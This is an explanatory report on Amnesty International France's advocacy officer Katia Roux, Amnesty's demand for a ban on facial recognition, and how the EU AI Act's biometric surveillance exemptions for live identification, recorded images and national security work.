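# Katia Roux, Amnesty International France and the biometric surveillance rules of the EU AI Act

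## Who Katia Roux is and what was being negotiated

Katia Roux is an advocacy officer (*chargée de plaidoyer*) at Amnesty International France, the French section of the human rights organisation. She works on technology and human rights, and presents her section's positions to French lawmakers and journalists. Amnesty wants a complete ban on facial recognition that identifies people. It pressed for one between 2021 and 2024, while the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The final law bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except in listed cases, and Amnesty rejected that compromise.

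### Roux's public record

Roux's work also covers social media. On 28 May 2025 she testified to deputies investigating TikTok, alongside Anne Savinel-Barras, the president of Amnesty International France. The transcript is in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025). Roux presented an Amnesty investigation from late 2023 in which researchers ran test accounts by hand. She said that videos playing down or romanticising depression, self-harm and suicide flooded the accounts' feeds within three to twenty minutes. She also described Amnesty's earlier work on the harassment of women on Twitter and on Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

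On the AI Act itself, her own statements from the years of negotiation are few. Two public interventions between 2021 and 2024 deal with the kind of technology that the Act covers, and both arose from French affairs:

- 14 December 2022. Roux appeared before a fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, on the use of security-camera images against crime. The witness list gives her post as *chargée de plaidoyer libertés*, advocacy officer for civil liberties. She shared a round table with Nathalie Tehio of the Ligue des droits de l'homme (LDH, the French human rights league). Amnesty International France's *Fiche thématique : surveillance en France* (2023), a briefing for the section's members, sums up its testimony in one line: biometric identification technologies are incompatible with human rights.
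- 2024, before the Paris Olympics opened in late July. For Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Paris Olympics crowd scans fuel AI surveillance fears*, Roux called the Games "a huge opportunity to test this type of surveillance" and said that they were paving the way for facial recognition. The remark travelled: Digi.no's *KI-overvåking bekymrer* carried it in the Norwegian trade press.

Neither item records her judgment of a draft of the Act, though French newspaper and broadcast archives may hold more. Her clearest words about the law came after its adoption. On 25 March 2026 she testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence, whose transcript is in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). She told the deputies that Amnesty had several times pointed out gaps in the AI Act and in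 the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but that the EU's rules, though imperfect, were the best guarantees available. By then, her concern was that the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, could open the way to unlawful surveillance and to discriminatory profiling in policing and welfare.

So by 2026 Roux was arguing against weakening a law that her organisation had condemned. These positions are compatible, since someone who thinks a ban is too weak can still oppose weakening it further. But the 2026 testimony is poor evidence of what she said, or would have said, while the law was still being negotiated.

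### Who spoke for Amnesty on the Act

Amnesty International has international staff, headquartered in London, and national sections, including one in France. On the AI Act, the international staff generally responded publicly to each stage of the process in Brussels, while the French section addressed the French public and French lawmakers.

The first of these reactions came from Rasha Abdul Rahim, director of Amnesty Tech, the organisation's technology programme. She criticised the Commission's draft in Amnesty International's *EUROPE: Proposed legislation too weak to protect us from dangerous AI systems* (2021). In 2023 and 2024 the usual spokesperson was Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's advocacy adviser on AI regulation. He welcomed the European Parliament's vote for a broad ban in June 2023 and asked for more. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general, addressed governments and leading politicians.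 She wrote to the members of the European Parliament in charge of the file about the treatment of migrants, in an open letter recorded in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* by EDRi (European Digital Rights), the network that led the coalition to which Amnesty belonged. In Amnesty International's *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), she told those three governments not to give in to the technology industry, which was resisting rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

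The division was not strictly geographical, as Hakobyan also responded when French deputies voted in March 2023 to allow AI-assisted video surveillance at the Olympics. In Amnesty International's *France allowing mass surveillance at Olympics undermines efforts to regulate AI* (2023), he linked the vote to the talks in Brussels and asked the European Parliament to take a strong position on banning such technologies.

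The French section published mostly in its own name, not Roux's. In a 2023 briefing, it called for a total ban on facial recognition and remote biometric recognition that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. Its petition *La France ne doit pas devenir la championne de la surveillance* (2025) makes the case to the public. In *Sommet mondial pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), a press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the section asked states to outlaw facial recognition for identification and to refuse sweeping exemptions for the military, the police or national security. The section and the international staff asked for the same ban, so Roux can fairly represent that demand.

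French official records make individual statements easy to misattribute. For example, the cover of the March 2026 transcript lists Roux under "Amnesty International", although she opened by saying that she spoke for Amnesty International France. The best-known condemnation of the December 2023 deal, Amnesty International's *EU: Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, came from Hakobyan, not Roux.

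### Four things a camera system can do

The dispute over the Act is about what software does with a face or a body, and when. A single railway station can illustrate all the cases.

Real-time identification compares faces with a database while people are still in front of the camera. For example, police might load photographs of wanted people into a system at the ticket gates. The system scans every traveller who walks through, wanted or not, and if a face matches, it alerts officers in time to stop that person on the platform.

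Retrospective identification, called "post" remote biometric identification in the legal text, makes the same comparison later, on recorded images. If someone steals a bag in the station on Monday, an investigator might take a still from the recording on Wednesday and compare the thief's face with a collection of police photographs. CDT Europe (2023), the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained that the draft Act treated this separately from real-time identification and aimed its prohibition at real-time use. Abdul Rahim had objected in 2021 that this would let police go on applying non-live facial recognition to CCTV footage.

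Retrospective identification can be narrow, or it can be applied to a whole crowd that has been filmed. The deputies who heard Roux in 2022 recommended that two forensic services, one in the police and one in the gendarmerie, have facial recognition software in judicial cases to confirm comparisons already made by hand. The purpose of identification matters as much as its timing. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced in November 2026 that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify people taking part in the protest movement then under way. The deputies' mission had heard La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, on the same day as Roux.

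Biometric categorisation software sorts people into groups by their bodily features, without needing their names. A camera at a station entrance might label each traveller by presumed ethnicity, and guards might then search the bags of one group. LDH's open letter *Do not trade away our rights* (2023), sent during the last days of negotiation, listed race, sex, sexuality, religion and political opinions among the grounds on which police could discriminate with such systems and with predictive policing. The signatories accused member states of pushing for this. Some of these traits cannot be determined from a face, so any label a system assigns for them is a guess, and the person labelled has no obvious way to learn of it.

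Algorithmic video surveillance (in French *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, or VSA) uses software to detect events in camera footage and alert the control room, for example when a suitcase has stood alone on a platform for several minutes. The French Sénat, in a summary on the Olympics law, describes it as algorithmic processing of images from fixed cameras or drones to detect, in real time, predetermined events that may reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. At the Games, it was meant to detect abandoned packages and weapons, among other things. Digi.no noted that French law forbade tools that recognise faces.

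The French government and campaigners disagree about whether VSA belongs in the same family as the other three. The government wrote into the law that VSA has nothing to do with biometrics. Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*, from a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance, calls this entirely false, because the software analyses gestures, body shapes and gait. This objection seems stronger for some events than for others. A program can look for a lone suitcase mainly by tracking an object, but it has to interpret a body to notice that somebody has collapsed. Amnesty International France argues more broadly in its 2023 briefing that systems that analyse or predict behaviour can be as intrusive as systems that identify people, which would make the biometric label less important.

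### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the draft, and both must approve it for it to pass.

Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first. In the Council, much of that work falls to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A single government therefore cannot block the text without allies. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue, with the Commission as broker. If they agree, both institutions still have to vote for the common text.

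The two institutions took opposing positions on biometric surveillance. Karen Melchior, in *AI Act*, writes that the Commission's ban was full of loopholes and that Parliament opposed them. Melchior negotiated the file for the liberal Renew group in the legal affairs committee and is not a neutral source, but campaigners outside Parliament described its position in much the same way. *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), a Euronews opinion piece from the last phase of negotiations, blamed pressure from national governments for putting the ban at risk. Lawmakers spent that November arguing over how much leeway to give the police.

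The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission published its proposal. It prohibited real-time identification in publicly accessible places, with so many exceptions, in CDT Europe's judgement, that they "effectively swallow the rule".
- December 2022: the Council adopted its position. In the same month Roux testified in Paris and the French government adopted its Olympics bill.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament voted to ban most uses of biometric systems for mass surveillance in public, after a committee vote on 11 May. This gave its negotiators a mandate and had no legal force of its own.
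- 8 December 2023: Parliament and Council reached a political deal. As Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023), in *Europe reaches landmark deal on AI Act*, reported for Reuters, the final session took nearly 15 hours and followed a debate of almost 24 hours the day before. Details remained open, and the reporters warned that they could still change the text. The Conseil de l'UE (2023) announced a list of outright bans that included the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV.
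- 13 March 2024: Parliament adopted the Act. Hakobyan responded the same day, in Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies*, that lawmakers had put the interests of industry and law enforcement before people's rights. The Council gave its approval in May.
- 2 February 2025: the first prohibitions took effect, among them the one on real-time identification by police. The Good Lobby (2025), a civil society organisation, described the date as the day on which governments would gain the power to track people in public spaces. That puts the exceptions before the rule. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) is closer to the text, with its "in-principle ban" and its warning that wide exceptions may legitimise the practice.

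## The demand for a complete ban and the reasons given for it

In its May 2023 briefing for members, Amnesty International France demanded a complete ban on facial recognition and remote biometric recognition in public and in places open to the public, whether run by a government or a private company. It also wanted a ban on three technologies that evaluate people: biometric categorisation, emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from a face or voice) and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics).

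Amnesty's formal recommendation is limited to technologies that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. A government could read that limit as permitting milder uses, but Amnesty makes no such exception for identification. *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty International's report on Israel's surveillance of Palestinians, classes all facial recognition for identification as a technology of mass surveillance. The report does not cover one-to-one checks, such as an airport gate comparing a traveller with a passport photograph.

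Much of the French wording follows an open letter of June 2021. Amnesty International (2021) drafted it with Access Now, EDRi, Human Rights Watch and two groups from India and Brazil, and more than 170 organisations signed it, from 55 countries by EDRi's count. The signatories rejected a moratorium because, in their view, further study would only confirm that the technology had to be banned. They also wanted governments to stop funding the technology, keep its results out of criminal trials, tell people who had been scanned without their knowledge, and compensate those it had harmed. They criticised private firms as well, because some suppliers were pooling watchlists of "suspicious" people compiled by untrained staff and sharing them among clients.

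Amnesty's French section recommended banning only the use of these systems. In April 2021, a statement by Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty's international staff also called for a ban on their development, sale and export. A ban on use alone would let European companies keep selling abroad systems that European police could not use.

Reclaim Your Face, the campaign that EDRi led, tried to bring the matter before the Commission through a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal request by EU citizens for new legislation. According to Attac France's *Une ICE (Initiative citoyenne européenne) pour un avenir sans surveillance biométrique*, the initiative needed one million signatures from at least seven EU countries within a year to oblige the Commission to respond. The organisers already distrusted bans with exceptions. They said that EU law prohibited the processing of biometric data in principle,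 but that powerful actors were exploiting the exceptions to bring the technology into public spaces.

### Why the ban had to cover recorded images

In 2021, Abdul Rahim objected that the draft ban did not cover recorded footage, and she added that police could also take images from people's social media accounts without their consent.

Two years later, in April 2023, the Euronews article *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* developed her objection. The Commission had argued that the delay in retrospective identification gave time to reduce the risks. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi and Maryam and Mahmoudi of Amnesty replied in the article that delay adds a risk of its own. Police can identify someone weeks or months after a demonstration, a visit to an abortion clinic or a conversation with a journalist, so nobody can know at the time whether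 being there will matter later.

Their main example was a 2019 burglary at a logistics company in France. Investigators ran the security footage through a facial recognition system, which listed two hundred possible suspects. Police picked out one of them, "Mr H", and charged him, although no physical evidence connected him to the crime. The court refused to tell his lawyer how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

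This case is a good argument against trusting a match and against keeping the method secret from the defence. It is a weaker argument against mass surveillance, since the investigators had a specific crime and footage of the people who committed it. The mass element was the government database of eight million facial images with which they compared the footage. The article's American example is closer to the fear about protest. New York police spent four hours at the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser, after identifying him retrospectively from a demonstration.

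### The argument in steps

Amnesty's reasoning, spread over the open letter, the French briefing and its legal analysis, comes down to this:

1. To find one person in a crowd, a system has to scan everybody in it.
2. People who know or suspect that someone is watching them are less willing to protest or speak.
3. Both the errors and the cameras fall most heavily on minorities.
4. No technical or legal safeguard removes these harms.
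5. Governments should therefore ban the technology.

Human rights law allows a state to interfere with privacy if a clear and public law permits it, the aim is legitimate, and the measure is necessary and proportionate to that aim. *Automated Apartheid* concentrates on the last condition. Facial recognition used for identification collects biometric data from people who are not suspected of anything, and Amnesty International holds that such indiscriminate surveillance is never proportionate.

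Roux's fullest explanation of the second step seems to be in an undated article on the Paris Olympics in the school newspaper of the Collège Le Ferronay in Normandy. Alice and Nathan quote her there as saying that "we don't act the same way when we know or think we're watched". She said this could lead people to think twice before joining a gathering or expressing themselves. She was talking about algorithmic video surveillance, which does not identify individuals. So on her account, believing they are watched is enough to change how people act, and a promise to switch off the identification function would not help much, because passers-by cannot check it. The difficulty with this argument is that ordinary CCTV also makes people feel watched, and the briefing does not ask for a ban on that.

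The same article paraphrases Roux as saying that the Russian authorities allowed facial recognition for the 2018 football World Cup, kept it afterwards and used it to arrest opponents. Other reporting broadly supports this account. Moscow launched a pilot at metro and railway stations near the Luzhniki Stadium before the tournament, and The Moscow Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Leads to World Cup Arrest* (2018) reported that it flagged a theft suspect during the Russia–Spain match. According to Reuters (2021), the mayor's office announced the metro system in 2018 as a way to spot wanted criminals. By early 2021, police were using it to stop other people. Ekaterina Schulmann told Reuters that police had stopped her husband in the metro after a protest because "face control had reacted".

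In Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021), the organisation's Moscow director responded to the detention of activists and at least three journalists whom police had identified by facial recognition at a rally for Alexei Navalny on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission published its proposal. Reuters later interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. According to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*, officers had indicated to all but one that they had been identified using biometrics.

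The newspaper also attributes to Roux the view that this kind of surveillance has never produced results. Taken literally, that is too strong, as the arrest at the World Cup shows. Amnesty International France's briefing makes the more careful claim that nobody has shown AI-assisted surveillance to work against crime or terrorism.

The signatories of the 2021 letter did not want to rest their case on accuracy, though they pointed out that facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin. Better training data might reduce the systems' errors, they wrote, but would "only perfect them as instruments of surveillance". An accurate system would still do harm if a police force that discriminates used it.

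### What Amnesty's researchers found

Amnesty's global campaign, Ban the Scan, produced three substantial pieces of field research in these years. Some came much closer than others to observing facial recognition in use.

More than 7,000 volunteers examined street-level photographs of New York's intersections and found over 25,500 public and private cameras. Three people analysed each intersection, according to Amnesty International Canada. Data scientists then compared the camera locations with census figures and with records of stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD’s Surveillance Machine* reports that areas with more stops had greater exposure to cameras that could feed facial recognition. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of such cameras rose with the share of non-white residents.

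The researchers also modelled the routes of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, assuming that a police dome camera can capture a recognisable face at up to about 120 metres. Someone walking from the nearest subway station to Washington Square Park would have been in range for nearly the whole route, and someone walking a sample route near the Barclays Center in Brooklyn would have been in range for about 95% of it.

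This supports the third step as far as the placement of cameras goes, but the study measured only exposure. A camera that could supply images for facial recognition may never have done so, and cameras may cluster for other reasons, such as busy shopping streets. The police used the technology in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019 but refused to release records that might have shown where and why. Amnesty sued, and in 2022 a court ordered the police to disclose more than 2,700 documents about surveillance of the protests, according to Amnesty International USA.

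The Hyderabad study, done with the Internet Freedom Foundation and the free-expression group Article 19, was smaller. Local volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the researchers assumed, based on technical specifications in police documents, that each camera had a field of vision of at least 30 metres. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* reports that 53.7% of the area was under surveillance in Kala Pathar and 62.7% in Kishan Bagh. The second figure looks like an error, since the areas given on the same page work out to 67.2%. The city was meanwhile building a command centre that could reportedly process images from up to 600,000 cameras.

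These numbers are relevant to the first step because they show how much of a neighbourhood a scanning system could cover, though not that one was scanning it. Amnesty's investigators also found dozens of videos in which Hyderabad police photographed people in the street, sometimes after telling them to remove their masks. In Amnesty International's *India* (2021), Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi said only that these pictures "could be used for facial recognition". The police defended the cameras by saying that one camera is worth a hundred officers, according to ThePrint's *Amnesty flags CCTV surveillance ‘risk’ in Hyderabad*.

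The strongest evidence of actual use comes from Hebron and East Jerusalem. For *Automated Apartheid*, researchers interviewed 21 people there in May and June 2022, verified 39 videos and surveyed cameras across ten square kilometres of East Jerusalem. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, supplied testimony from soldiers. These accounts describe Red Wolf, a system at Hebron checkpoints that scans Palestinians, adds people to its records without their consent and helps determine whether they may pass. Its databases contain data only on Palestinians. Soldiers also had a phone app, Blue Wolf, that ranked units by how many Palestinians they photographed.

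This is about as direct as evidence of discrimination can be. It also supports the second step, but there the software's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other conditions. Eyad, a Hebron resident, told Amnesty that a checkpoint had "killed all forms of social life" on his street. Amnesty International UK's *Israel using previously unreported facial recognition system* shows that he was describing the checkpoint together with a heavy military presence and nearly thirty years of restrictions.

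The study had other limits. The researchers could not carry out a full camera survey in Hebron because of fears for staff safety. For security reasons, they did not approach Israeli officials during the research, and the state had not answered a letter of 19 April 2023 by the time of publication.

### Could any safeguard work?

None of this research tests the fourth step. Hyderabad had no law on remote biometric surveillance, and the Palestinians in Hebron's checkpoint zone live under military rule. Abuse in such places shows what happens without safeguards, but it is weak evidence about a system that requires a judge's warrant. Amnesty's own *Automated Apartheid* describes deterrence as especially likely where states fail to enact adequate safeguards, including transparency. If so, better rules should reduce it. Even Amnesty's Indian partner, the Internet Freedom Foundation, hedged its call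 for a ban on government use by also asking the authorities to halt their projects until a law provided sufficient privacy safeguards.

The signatories of the 2021 letter wrote that no safeguard could "ever fully eliminate" the threat. That is probably true, but it is also true of telephone tapping and police firearms, which most countries regulate rather than ban. The argument for a ban also needs the premise that the remaining risk always outweighs the benefit. The signatories assert this on the grounds that the existence of the tools creates a constant temptation to extend their use and that no oversight can reliably prevent it. Moscow is an example of such an extension, but opponents of the Russian government can expect little help from the courts. The case of Mr H is more troubling for a European reader because he had a lawyer and a trial and still got no explanation of the match, though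 a right to disclosure might have given him one.

Amnesty has a better argument, which does not depend on abuse. If scanning a crowd without suspicion is disproportionate in itself, then the violation is complete once the system has read the faces, and a warrant or an audit comes too late. Someone who accepts this can oppose live identification even by the best-run police force. But a complete ban also has to hold for a one-hour search of a single station for a kidnapped child. The argument also fits narrow retrospective searches less well, since an investigator with a still of a burglar does have a suspect. Against those searches, Amnesty has to rely on arguments about errors, secrecy and the size of the databases.

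The French Senate's law committee had proposed the opposite approach a year before the briefing. Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain (2022), in *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public*, argued that the risk depends on the use, so the law should rule on each use separately. The three rapporteurs came from the right, the centre and the Socialist group, and the committee adopted their report unanimously. They had heard from Anne-Sophie Simpere, Roux's colleague at Amnesty International France. The organisation's briefing fairly summarised their conclusion that some uses could legitimately be tried and others should be ruled out.

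The two sides agreed on more than one might expect. The senators too wanted to ban social scoring, emotion analysis and categorisation by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, with exceptions for scientific research in the last two cases and for health in the case of emotion analysis. They would also have prohibited live biometric surveillance in public, particularly at demonstrations and near places of worship. But they allowed three exceptions:

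- criminal investigations, to follow someone who has just committed a serious offence, or to look for wanted offenders and missing people within a limited area and time;
- the protection of major events and sensitive sites against a terrorist threat;
- intelligence work, in the face of imminent threats to national security.

For recorded images, the senators proposed a trial limited to the most serious crimes, under the control of the magistrate in charge, and a separate power for the intelligence services. All of this would have run for three years under an experimental law, and independent experts would have published evaluations. In the full report, *Reconnaissance faciale et ses risques au regard de la protection des libertés* (2022), the senators accepted that algorithms perform differently by sex, age and skin colour, but noted that the gaps were narrowing.

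Their scheme addresses much of the evidence that Amnesty had gathered. It would rule out any system like the one in Hebron, as well as live scanning of a protest march. It is weakest on who gives permission. A magistrate would authorise use in criminal cases, but the prefect, who represents the government locally, would authorise it for event security. Roux directs her Russian example at exactly this kind of proposal, a trial that begins with a big event and a limited purpose. An expiry date forces lawmakers to review the scheme, but they may simply renew it.

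Daubresse and de Belenet turned the recommendations into a bill. The law committee approved an amended version on 31 May 2023, according to the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2023). Two weeks later, the European Parliament voted for a position much closer to Amnesty's demand.

### Amnesty's response to Parliament's vote

Speaking for Amnesty International, Mher Hakobyan welcomed the vote of 14 June 2023 as a landmark but had two reservations. He again argued against relying on safeguards, saying that "the only safeguard against RBI [remote biometric identification] is an outright ban".

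One was about migrants, refugees and asylum seekers. Parliament had not banned systems that profile them in discriminatory ways or assess them as risks, nor the forecasting tools that authorities use to stop people from reaching or crossing a border. The other was about trade. He wanted the final Act to prohibit the development, sale and export of mass surveillance technology as well as its use. Amnesty had a concrete reason to press this, because its researchers had found cameras from TKH Security, a Dutch company, in East Jerusalem. Amnesty could not establish who supplied the facial recognition software, but many of the camera models it identified there could run such software out of the box.

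## How the exemptions work and why Amnesty rejected them

Parliament held to its ban on live facial recognition for less than six months. On 8 December 2023, as the last round of talks overran, a coalition of civil society groups made a final attempt to save the ban. In an open letter, LDH's *Lettre ouverte aux négociateurs de la loi européenne sur l'IA* (2023), they accused member states of seeking "blanket national security exemptions", the freedom to export AI systems that the EU was about to ban, and exemptions from the transparency rules for police and migration authorities. Negotiators reached a deal that night which gave the governments at least part of each demand.

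The Council of the EU's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) announced the terms on 9 December. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The final text broadly follows the announcement but gives the police more freedom in several places.

### Live identification: Article 5

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 33* summarises them, and a law firm's reprint, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, has the exact wording:

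- searching for certain victims of crime and for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

The second purpose is wider than Parliament's side had suggested in December. MaltaToday's *MEPs climb down on request for unconditional ban on live facial recognition* reported it as covering only terrorism.

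Annex II has sixteen entries: terrorism; trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs and nuclear material; murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; the sexual exploitation of children; kidnapping and hostage-taking; organised or armed robbery; the hijacking of aircraft or ships; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court; environmental crime; sabotage; and taking part in a criminal organisation involved in any of these. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, point out how general "environmental crime" is. The scope of the list can also vary, because national law defines each offence and sets its maximum sentence.

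None of this gives a police force the power to switch on a system. The procedure, which the compliance company Prighter reprints from Article 5(3), depends on national rules and runs like this:

1. The country passes a law that permits live identification for some or all of the three purposes. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions there.
2. Police send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them.
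3. In a justified emergency, they may start without an answer, but they have to send the request within 24 hours.
4. If the authority refuses, they stop at once and delete the data and the results.

The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires an "express and specific" authorisation for each use, so a judge could not approve a standing programme. Parliament's negotiators had announced prior judicial authorisation, but the adopted text lets an administrative body authorise a use. The duty to delete does not cover images that police lawfully acquired under another law, according to the recital as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX. Police could presumably keep ordinary CCTV footage after a refusal and then search it under the looser rules for recorded images.

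The ban on biometric categorisation is weaker. Article 5 prohibits systems that infer people's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation from their biometric data, but the ban does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues take this to mean that police may use such systems freely. That is the natural reading, but the phrase follows an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so a court might limit it to those datasets.

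### Recorded images: Article 26(10)

The Act does not ban retrospective identification but classes it as high-risk, so police may use it if they and their suppliers meet certain duties. The boundary with live identification is vague. Under recital 17, real-time systems use "live or near-live" material, while retrospective systems identify people only after "a significant delay". Police may not use a short delay to avoid the rules on live identification, but the recital does not specify how long a significant delay is.

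The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of police. Investigators searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26 does not require the administrative authority to be independent.

The most important exception lets police use the software without authorisation to identify a possible suspect for the first time, provided that they work from objective, checkable facts directly linked to the offence. Identifying an unknown person is the most obvious reason to use the software. French police found "Mr H" through such a search after the logistics burglary, and Article 26(10) would not have required anyone to approve it. The Act forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal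 effects based solely on a match, but they could argue that they had not relied on the software alone in Mr H's case, because a detective had picked him from a list of two hundred.

Each use must still be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may never run untargeted searches, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat or a particular missing person. They must record each use in the case file, show the record to regulators on request and submit annual reports, excluding sensitive operational data. Member states may pass stricter laws.

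The adopted text departs most from the December announcement on how serious the crime must be. Parliament's negotiators had promised searches only for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the adopted text requires only "a criminal offence". AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition analysis to which Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty contributed, complains that suspicion of any crime would now be enough and that this is a lower threshold than in existing EU data protection law. The first complaint is right. The second is less worrying than it sounds, because Article 26(10) leaves the EU's data protection directive for police in force, and police must still follow it where it is stricter.

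### National security: Article 2(3)

The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as their makers or users supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In December, the Council had announced an exclusion for systems used only for military or defence purposes, and had given a general assurance that the law would not affect member states' powers over national security. The adopted wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts national security on the same terms as defence. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* confirms that this includes private entities, so it also covers a contractor working for an intelligence service.

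AlgorithmWatch and its partners warned that governments could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They also saw no clear national procedure for checking whether the threat was genuine. Maggiore and colleagues go further, writing that police with national-security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations. They give too little weight to the word "exclusively" in the exemption. Under recital 24, the Act covers a system that police also use for law enforcement, and keeping order at a march or catching offenders there is law enforcement. In practice, though, outsiders can hardly check how a service uses a system that it does not have to register.

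The legality of the exclusion is also disputed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that it goes against 2020 and 2022 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on French telecommunications companies that had kept customer data on national-security grounds. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, the Court held that private companies doing national-security work remain subject to EU law, and that a state must interpret the exception very narrowly and justify it.

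The rulings were about telephone and internet data, so they do not by themselves invalidate any part of the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* also finds a conflict with the case law, but suggests that the damage may be limited because other laws still apply and because national security is hard to separate from public security. Given that overlap, a judge might bring a system back under the Act because police also use it against ordinary crime, but a government might also relabel a public-order problem as a national security threat to avoid the Act. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* predicts substantial litigation over the Act's security exemptions, including this one.

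### One demonstrator, three routes

Whether the Act lets the authorities use facial recognition to identify a woman filmed at a demonstration depends on what she did, when they search and which authority is searching.

| What she did | Police, live, during the march | Police, from recordings, days later | Intelligence service, solely for national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marched peacefully | No | No, without a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person | The Act does not apply |
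| Broke a shop window | No, because ordinary vandalism is not in Annex II | Yes, and the first identification needs no authorisation | The Act does not apply |
| Seriously injured an officer | Yes, with a national law, a four-year maximum sentence and an authorisation | Yes, and the first identification needs no authorisation | The Act does not apply |

Police may not search for the peaceful marcher, but if a judge authorises a live search for the person who injured the officer, the system scans every face within range, including hers. Parliament's negotiators said such searches would be limited in time and place, which reduces the number of bystanders scanned but cannot bring it to zero.

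In the broken window case, an investigator can take a still from Saturday's footage on Monday and run it against police photographs without anyone's permission. If that produces a name and the investigator then wants to trace the woman through other recordings, she has become a suspect and the 48-hour rule applies. Article 26(10) sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, so if attending a banned march is a crime, a government that bans one may allow police to identify everyone in it this way.

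The Act does not require an intelligence service that wants to map the movement to identify an offence, obtain authorisation, record the use in a police file or send an annual report. National intelligence law may impose its own conditions. If police later use the same system to build a prosecution, the Act applies to that use. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the service only gives police a name.

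### What Amnesty objected to

Hakobyan responded to the December deal before there was a final text. In Amnesty International's statement, he mainly objected to the lack of a full ban. He said that the three EU institutions had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" across the Union. His objection covers the three purposes in Article 5(1)(h) and all of Article 26(10). Since he holds that no safeguard can prevent the harm, tighter drafting would not have satisfied him.

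The Council argued that police must remain able to use AI in their essential work. It said the deal limited live identification to exceptional, strictly necessary uses involving victims of certain crimes, real threats and people suspected of the most serious offences. That fairly describes most of what the EU adopted on live identification, but not the rules on recorded images, which allow identification for offences as minor as breaking a window.

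Whether the deal greenlit anything is disputed. The coalition's 2024 analysis likewise says that the Act "paves the way" to legalising some live uses for the first time in the EU. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, disagrees with this description. He told Maggiore and colleagues that it is wrong to conclude "that because there are exceptions then things are allowed", since many national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights, and he expects the exemptions to have little effect in practice. The structure of Article 5 supports him, because an exception there only lifts the EU's ban and leaves it to national lawmakers to authorise the uses, though this is less reassuring in a country whose government wants to do so.

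Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same reporters that in most cases oversight "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". The people affected by public-sector AI are often in no position to complain, or do not trust that anyone will take a complaint seriously. Her criticism applies least to live identification, which normally requires permission first. It applies fully to the first identification from a recording, which requires no permission and which the person may never find out about.

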